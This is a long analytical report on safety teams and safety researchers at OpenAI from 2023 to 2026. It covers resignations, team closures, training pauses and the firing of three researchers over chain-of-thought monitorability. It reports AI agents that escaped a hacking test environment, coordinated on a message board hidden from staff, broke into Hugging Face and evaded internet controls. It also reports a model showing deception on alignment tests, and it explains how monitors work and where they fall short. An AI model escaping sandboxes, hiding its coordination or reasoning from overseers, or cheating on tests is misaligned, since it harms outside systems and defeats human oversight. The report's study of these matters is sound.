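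If the lawyer did ask about the team's loyalty, the question is the most direct evidence that the November crisis had damaged the team's standing with management. But the account comes from Aschenbrenner, who has an obvious interest in the matter. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment, so the company's reasons are publicly known mainly through his account. He conceded that he had probably been annoying about security and could have been more diplomatic, and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep employing someone who disagreed with its direction.

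Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but he also saw the weakness in this argument. The board supervised management and was responsible for keeping the company to its mission, so telling directors about a security problem was close to what the structure was for. It was a much more orthodox way to object than Gebru's email to a list of colleagues. It also seems to have had an effect, since the board raised the subject with management, but OpenAI still dismissed Aschenbrenner.

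No comparable account from Izmailov is available. His dismissal means that OpenAI acted against two people with links to safety work at the same time, but there is too little public evidence about why to draw a conclusion about him.

### Resignations and dissolution

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike posted only "I resigned" the same day (Fortune, 2024). He explained his resignation at length on 17 May, the day after his last day at the company.

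Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" for some time, until they reached a "breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had at times struggled to get compute (CNN, 2024). *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his best-known complaint, that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Extracts in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* show him asking the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring, preparedness for the next models and their effects on society. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change its culture.

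In Hirschman's terms, both men chose exit, but only Leike combined it with voice. When he resigned, he publicly named compute as a point of conflict, which the team's closure alone would not have revealed. Four days later, Kahn's sources supplied the detail about the 20% pledge.

Bloomberg reported the team's dissolution on the day of Leike's posts. After the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), citing Wired, reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models.

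Altman and Brockman replied jointly to Leike, thanking him and writing that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They called for rigorous testing, world-class security, a tight feedback loop between testing and development, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took the reply as a sign that OpenAI would put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. The reply, as he reports it, did not address the compute pledge.

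A respectable argument for the approach that Altman and Brockman described is that researchers can measure the faults of an existing model, whereas a method for controlling a superhuman system may rest on wrong guesses about how that system will work. But the superalignment team's approach differed less from theirs than this suggests. The team had said in its announcement that researchers could study many of these problems with existing models, and it reported experiments on such models in its December paper.

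Another possibility is that OpenAI's leaders had come to think superintelligence was further away than they had supposed, which would make the work less urgent. The Decoder raised this explanation but cast doubt on it, noting that Schulman, who was taking over the work, had recently said on a podcast that AGI might be only two or three years off.

### Who stayed, and what replaced the team

About ten days after the dissolution, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Altman and three other directors: board chairman Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that the committee would spend 90 days evaluating the company's safety processes, then make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, as far as security allowed.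 In the same announcement, the company said it had begun training its next frontier model.

The committee's charge differed somewhat from the superalignment team's, although Morris described them as the same. The team did scientific research and had no authority over products, while the committee was to advise on "critical safety and security decisions" for all of OpenAI's projects. In principle, the committee could influence more of OpenAI's work than the team had. It could also be less independent, because Altman helped write recommendations about the company he ran and then sat on the board that received them. The team's research went to Schulman rather than the committee, and by August he had also left the company.

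Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Besides Schulman, Goldman names Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov among those who left.

Kokotajlo's figures are the estimate of one former employee, who still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI. They cover a wider group than the superalignment team, so they should not be subtracted from the 25 people OpenAI reassigned in May. OpenAI's spokesperson did not give Goldman a different count, but said the company was proud of its record on safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. Prominent people were also leaving other parts of OpenAI. Peter Deng, the vice president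 of consumer product, left the same summer and Murati announced her departure in September, so some of the turnover may have had little to do with safety.

Kokotajlo believed that the safety researchers shared a motive, though he could not speak for all of them. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said, describing people "individually giving up". This is close to the pattern that Schoppa predicts when people can leave but lose something by doing so. Kokotajlo also said that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence on what was considered fit to publish. Google's researchers had made a similar complaint in 2020.

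Some superalignment researchers who stayed at OpenAI continued similar projects on other teams. No public record shows which teams they joined, how much compute they received or whether OpenAI still counted any of their work towards its 20% compute pledge. The company has since closed other groups, including a seven-person mission alignment team it created in 2024, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

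### What the case tests

The superalignment team asked for less than Gebru did in one respect, because OpenAI had already publicly agreed to its request. Managers had announced that the work mattered and deserved a large budget, so the team did not need to persuade them. The dispute was over whether they would keep that commitment when other projects wanted the same processors.

A public promise can give internal advocates leverage if breaking it would embarrass the company, but only if someone outside management notices. Only OpenAI knew how much compute it had in July 2023, how much it later acquired and which projects used it. The researchers knew roughly what they were getting, but confidentiality and the fear of losing their shares discouraged them from telling anyone, so journalists learned about the refused requests only after the team no longer existed. A yearly minimum, a definition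 of qualifying work and an outside auditor would have made the pledge much harder to neglect, but managers would have been less willing to agree to it.

Sutskever's position is the harder part of the case to interpret. He had co-founded the company, led its research and sat on its board, which gave him more standing than any other advocate in these episodes. He used that standing to try to remove the chief executive and lost it when the attempt failed. The team depended on him, so it suffered for a decision that most of its members had no part in. If he had not voted against Altman, the team might have kept its protector and perhaps more of its budget. However, a single source says the shortage began before November, which gives some reason to doubt that he could have done much.

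It is also debatable how far, if at all, OpenAI's managers acted against safety. Fortune (2024) cautioned in May that Altman's direct part in the departures was unclear, and the refusals Kahn describes came from McGrew, Murati and others. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears of a rogue superintelligence were overblown. A manager who agreed with them could have concluded in good faith that the processors would do more good elsewhere, including on the safety of models already in use. OpenAI had also warned in the announcement that its research priorities would change.

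That argument would justify revising the pledge, and OpenAI could have done so openly by publishing a smaller figure or a later schedule and giving its reasons. Instead, the researchers had to ask for compute each quarter and received no explanation of what they were owed. Many had joined because of the commitment. If they had known how little it guaranteed, some might have gone elsewhere or bargained for firmer terms while OpenAI still needed to recruit them.

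## OpenAI's later team closures, 2024–26

OpenAI closed two more teams in the two years after it dissolved the superalignment team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denies this. By then its AI systems had broken into another company's computers, and it had paused some of its training on safety grounds for the first time. In most of the earlier cases a company turned down a request or ignored a warning, but this time OpenAI also slowed itself down, and it is unclear who or what made it do so.

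### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. His role concerned how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its work into other departments.

Brundage gave restrictions on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving, and Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint that summer. Such limits matter a great deal to an adviser with no authority over models, because he can only persuade people, and some of those he most needs to persuade work elsewhere. Brundage had also disagreed with Altman about China. He wanted the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, and warned that treating the matter as a contest would encourage people to cut corners.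 These disagreements were about general policy, so it is hard to tell whether he could ever have delayed a particular model.

Altman had announced another team, Mission Alignment, a month before Brundage left. According to Platformer, the announcement came on 25 September 2024, the same day Murati said she was leaving. Joshua Achiam led the team, whose job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. That purpose gave the team no decisions to make and no test that models had to pass. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team, transferred its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", a senior post without a team. He had left the company by August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

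### Preparedness and its heads

The Preparedness team had more to rely on, because OpenAI had written down what should happen when a model became dangerous. OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The revised version sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be adequate during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

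Under the Preparedness Framework, an employee who could show that a model had crossed a threshold could point to a published duty that followed from it, whereas the superalignment team's compute pledge had contained nothing so definite. But the Preparedness team did not decide what happened next. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, oversees the Framework and recommends the safeguards. The Preparedness team's leverage came more from information than from formal authority.

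The Preparedness team's leaders changed often. Its head, Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee later said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier led Facebook's Responsible AI team, took over. In the spring of 2025 he announced that he had stepped down to become an intern on a healthcare applications team because he wanted to write code again. OpenAI then said it had put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance and spread the remaining preparedness work across several teams.

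OpenAI revised the Framework that April. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but complained that it quietly dropped a promise to test model versions that had received extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, and the company replied that its practices were still rigorous. Whatever its merits, the revision showed the limits of a company's own rules, since the people they restrict can also amend them. The head of Preparedness, only a few months into the job, was poorly placed to resist.

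In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness. He held the post for about five months.

### Safety moves into research

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, and his job as head included the evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had moved safety under a research leader.

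The merger's obvious advantage is that Glaese can tell the researchers who train a model to fix the problems the safety staff find. But because she runs both groups, she can also settle disputes between them without anyone above her hearing about it. Under separate heads, such disputes might have reached Altman or the board.

Several other people with safety or ethics roles left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation. But OpenAI was also losing business executives, including its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, as it prepared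 to sell shares to the public. The company was replacing much of its leadership, so these departures alone are poor evidence that it was targeting safety staff.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools, attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which instructs a model to write code that exploits security flaws. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and four other services.

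The agents had been working together for months by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. Fortune (2026) adds that the company learned of the attack only about a week after it happened. Hugging Face had already disclosed it by then. OpenAI had been monitoring its agents only in the work it considered riskiest. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

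By every account, the Preparedness team still existed when the agents planned and carried out the attack, so its closure cannot have been the cause, but the team had not prevented the attack either. One reason may be that the Framework requires safeguards during development only once a model is rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its products would probably have stopped the attack. The company's own researchers were using a version of the technology with weaker protections than the one customers had.

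### What OpenAI disputes

The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, days after disclosing its agents' part in the attack, and that senior people in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the company needed "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration" between safety, security, research and model development.

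On 18 August OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. It gave the same statement to other outlets, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

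As The Next Web points out, OpenAI has not disputed that different senior people are now responsible for different risks. It denies that this amounts to disbanding the team. Accounts also differ on where these people work. The Financial Times placed them within existing teams, whereas OpenAI stressed that they report to the same boss in the safety organisation. This second disagreement matters more, because staff embedded in other teams may have to object to their own manager's launch.

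In its statement, OpenAI did not name a head of Preparedness or say how many people still do this work full time. Scandinaro stayed at the company in a narrower job, studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. A team with its own head seems to have become a set of specialists under a manager with other duties. "Absorption" describes this better than either side's wording. In April 2025, the company had also described preparedness work as spread across several teams, so in 2026 it may have been returning to an earlier arrangement.

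The Next Web gives arguments for and against the change. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, but regulators, reporters and employees can hold a named team responsible for a judgement about a dangerous model. The Next Web overstates this second point when it writes that the old team "owned that call", since the Framework assigns that role to the Safety Advisory Group. A separate team could, however, reach its own assessment and present it to the committee.

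### What OpenAI held back

The reorganisation would matter most if it left nobody able to stop dangerous work. In the eleven weeks after the attack, OpenAI held back work or a release at least five times, listed here with the reasons it gave or others reported.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in research systems that could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
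| 7 August | Internal work on Astra, a new model, that missed stricter security requirements | OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking ability | Many tasks were still on hold on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run for longer | The attack and the Astra tests | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Late September | Training, testing and running the most capable models with tools | An agent that got around internet controls | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards |
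| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day |

The Astra decision followed the Framework closely. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concluded the previous night, from a few days of evaluations and the opinions of experts, that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Forlini writes that the Framework committed OpenAI to pausing at this threshold. Strictly, it requires adequate safeguards during development, so any work that lacks them must pause.

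On 18 August OpenAI described its new controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The paused training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during this training or during evaluation. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models.

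That safety measure uses a lot of compute, as would the 20% that OpenAI promised for superalignment. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI became more or less generous. But the superalignment researchers had to ask managers for processors every quarter, while no one can run the model without the monitoring, so a manager who wants the experiment has to provide compute for the safeguard too.

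If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the cases described so far, an ethics or safety worker had to convince a manager that a product was dangerous enough to delay, whereas this rule calls for a pause even if the teams are unsure whether the breach is real. However, the rule covers only individual training runs and tests, not decisions to build or release a model, and management could withdraw it.

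By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced this, also said that safeguards had reduced the risk enough for the company to release the model soon. OpenAI released it two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first warning. By its own account, the company had improved a good deal in that time. It built a version of ExploitGym's hardest tasks that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

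The result did not carry over to Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled. Jain reportedly explained that the model had done badly on alignment tests and had shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI was therefore still running tests that a valuable model could fail, whatever had happened to the Preparedness team.

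### Who applied the brake

The decisions about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are the best evidence that OpenAI could restrain itself without a separate Preparedness team. Outsiders had no access to either model when OpenAI held it back, so only its own staff could have known the test results. Holding back also risked losing ground to its main rival, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it not to slow down. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outran its safety work. Forlini reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

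OpenAI's later statement makes that last claim harder to accept. In "Path to Astra", OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems. The agents had been cooperating for months before the incident without causing any pause. After the attack, Democratic members of the House of Representatives demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, a British regulator said it was monitoring the problem, and Delangue called for a law to make AI companies disclose attacks by their agents. Prominent safety experts also signed a public letter asking countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares, had strong reasons to avoid another incident.

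In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for biology, the company announced more safeguards and testing but did not pause training. It first said it had paused any development for safety reasons in August 2026. This fits the view that it took an attack on another company to make OpenAI stop. But the Framework requires less at High than at Critical, so it called for a more cautious response to Astra even without the attack.

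The pauses most likely had different causes. The attack clearly prompted the July shutdown of research systems and at least part of the two-week training pause, while internal tests prompted the restrictions on Astra and the cancelled release. All the tests took place under heavy outside attention, so nobody can say whether the same results would have stopped OpenAI under less scrutiny. The late September pause is harder to classify. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributes it to an agent that evaded OpenAI's internet controls during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

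The timing also gives less support than it first seems to the idea that closing the team removed a check on OpenAI's work. The Next Web remarked that the team had closed in July and the restraint had come in August, but it was writing before OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some work immediately after the attack, probably while the team still existed. On the Financial Times' dates, OpenAI held work back both before and after the closure.

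Even if the brake worked well, internal advocates may not have had any leverage. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both defended the pauses in public, and Pachocki said that laboratories and countries should start building ways to coordinate them. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, or whether anyone senior wanted to carry on. If its leaders already wanted a pause, the safety staff had good evidence and a receptive audience, which is valuable but closer to what Kate had when engineers agreed with her than to leverage. The pauses would be evidence of leverage only if the staff could have obtained them from leaders who did not want them.

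### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson left OpenAI in early October, days after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. He had worked there for three and a half years and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic headed "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

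Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as saying, "The time for trial and error is over." He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

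The history of the monitoring system supports Robinson, since OpenAI extended it to all such training and testing only after agents had used the gaps. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against him, because the company found the problem first and kept the model from the public. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, made a similar argument, saying that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

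Robinson, who had helped write the rules meant to restrain OpenAI, concluded that the problem was culture as well as rules, and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

OpenAI faced some outside pressure in November, when California sued it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed an internal culture that he said put growth ahead of safety. The same month, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its unreleased models, internal data and staff so that they could assess its safeguards. It linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had promised independent assessments.

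Observers disagreed about why OpenAI did this, much as they had about the pauses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced the company to act. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that nobody was forcing it to do anything. He welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the agreements fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

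## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang days before Robinson resigned. All three worked on safety or on getting models to act as people intend, and Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. They deny giving away any secrets, and Korbak and Balesni believe they were fired because of their safety work. The documents that could settle the dispute are private, but the case is still informative because these advocates could take their arguments to OpenAI's leaders and, by their account, had permission for their contacts with outsiders.

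### Reading a model's reasoning

Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on supervising AI systems by reading their reasoning. Wang was a co-author, as were senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article. The paper concerned reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI introduced such models in late 2024.

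A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A reasoning model uses this text as working memory, writing down intermediate results that it can refer to many steps later, which makes it better at mathematics and programming. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought, and the company that runs the model can read it even if customers can't.

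Chain-of-thought monitorability is the extent to which people can spot an AI model's bad behaviour by reading its written reasoning. Suppose an agent has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. If the agent rewrites the tests instead, its edits may look like ordinary work, but a sentence in its reasoning about passing the tests without fixing the fault would reveal the cheating. Agents write too much for people to read, so another AI system usually searches the text and refers suspicious passages to a person.

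The method is incomplete because a model does some of its computation without putting it into words, and what it writes may omit something that affected its answer. A written plan to cheat is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing is.

In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing designs that would make less of a model's reasoning visible. Putting every step into words is slow and loses detail, so a model that kept its intermediate steps as numbers might reason for longer and perform better. Researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". Balesni described the change as making AI systems "much better at thinking inside their heads".

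Korbak, Balesni and Wang objected that people would lose one of their best ways of catching a misbehaving model, which is to read its reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had just relied on the agents' reasoning to work out what had happened at Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October the company also said its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This only partly supports the researchers' argument, because OpenAI was testing its monitors on an attack it already knew about, and some of its monitoring inspects a model's internal activity instead of its words.

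Any company that gave up a stronger design on its own would risk falling behind rivals that adopted it, so the proposals that followed were for an agreement among companies.

### Balesni's proposal and METR's investigation

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, drafted one of these proposals. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning.

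Balesni told the Wall Street Journal that he shared the proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, whom the article does not name. He also sent it to Greenblatt, and said he had first removed company secrets and obtained OpenAI's authorisation to speak with Greenblatt about it. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers later described this in a letter as "cross-company work" on OpenAI's own commitments to keep its models monitorable.

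OpenAI had agreed to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Glaese, the new head of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak raised the concern that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact.

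METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak exchanged messages with him on Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was now both a campaigner against opaque model designs and an investigator with access to some of OpenAI's records. OpenAI's permission for employees to talk to him in one role did not obviously cover the other, and an employee who spoke to him often could easily have moved from one subject to the other.

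METR published its findings in late August, showing how large the attack had been and how far the agents had misbehaved, according to NPR's article *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). Korbak had helped outsiders produce a report that embarrassed OpenAI, though OpenAI had assigned him to do it.

### The leak and the phone checks

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". But Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, citing Agence France-Presse, says he acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. He also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor.

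Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set messages to delete automatically after a chosen time.

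About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak wrote that he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI declined to name the researchers at that point but said three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

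The researchers said nothing in public for a week. They then wrote a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and three of its advisory and oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. By 7 October, a research leader at OpenAI had answered the letter in a memo to staff. The researchers published the letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October.

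The letter recommended that OpenAI honour its promise to embed outside safety auditors, keep its most advanced models monitorable, and let its researchers go on talking openly with safety specialists elsewhere. In the staff memo, the research leader "strongly agreed" with all three. The blogger thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, because no company would announce that it opposed open discussion.

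OpenAI's public reply was also more cautious about monitorability than the letter. The researchers had written that OpenAI "must preserve" it, without making this depend on what rivals did. OpenAI answered that this "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", in a note printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). That wording leaves OpenAI room to wait for other companies. Balesni's proposal had also called for an agreement among companies. OpenAI's note listed research it had published on monitoring, but did not rule out any design.

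### Where the accounts conflict

The table sets out the positions that each side had taken by late October.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the firings | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons are a pretext |
| What they disclosed | It has not said | Nothing confidential, to anyone outside the company |
| Contact with outside safety groups | Some of the misconduct had nothing to do with that work; many OpenAI researchers work with such groups | Their contacts fell within their mandate, and board members and top executives knew of them |
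| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Wang and the executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason for firing her; she had asked it to remove the access |
| Safety advocacy | It played no part; OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns | Korbak thinks his warnings about monitoring were the reason |
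| Explanation | Employment matters are generally private | They received no written account of what they had mishandled |

OpenAI may be right that the three researchers mishandled information, and the researchers may be right that they disclosed nothing confidential. An employee can break the rules on handling information without any secret reaching an outsider, for instance by discussing a permitted subject on an app the company has not approved. If both sides are right, the dispute is about whether the breaches justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI would have overlooked them in someone who had caused it less trouble.

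OpenAI's public note referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak, however, wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He told the Wall Street Journal that the complaint was that he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". If the complaint was about Signal, OpenAI may have objected to the app rather than the conversations, but nobody at the company has said so.

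Wang's case is separate, although OpenAI has described all three in the same words. She was a programme manager on the safety team, and her main public cause was slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, which the letter says she named "pacing". She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department never removed it, although she had asked it to nearly a year earlier. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported this immediately and told nobody what the message contained.

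In its note, OpenAI says it will "continue to be extremely forgiving" of employees who make mistakes in good faith. If Wang's account is complete, she made such a mistake and admitted it, and OpenAI is less forgiving than it claims. The company's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, but she did not say what was. Her remark suggests that OpenAI objected to something Wang did with the access.

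OpenAI had tolerated very blunt criticism from the researchers, which is some evidence against their theory of retaliation. Thezvi quotes posts in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so, and Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower development, an idea that Altman endorsed in September. But most of this tolerance came before the Astra leak, when their criticism was embarrassing but did not involve the design of a flagship model.

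### What evidence would decide it

A few ordinary records would probably be enough in Wang's case. The mail system's logs should show how often she opened the executive's messages, and the IT department should still have her request to remove the access. The executive she notified knows when she did.

Balesni's case depends on who gave him the permission he says he had, whether it was in writing, and whether it covered sending Greenblatt a document as well as talking to him. Comparing the version he sent with the internal one would show whether he had removed the secrets. In Korbak's case, the important records are the terms on which OpenAI admitted METR and any instructions about communicating with METR's investigators.

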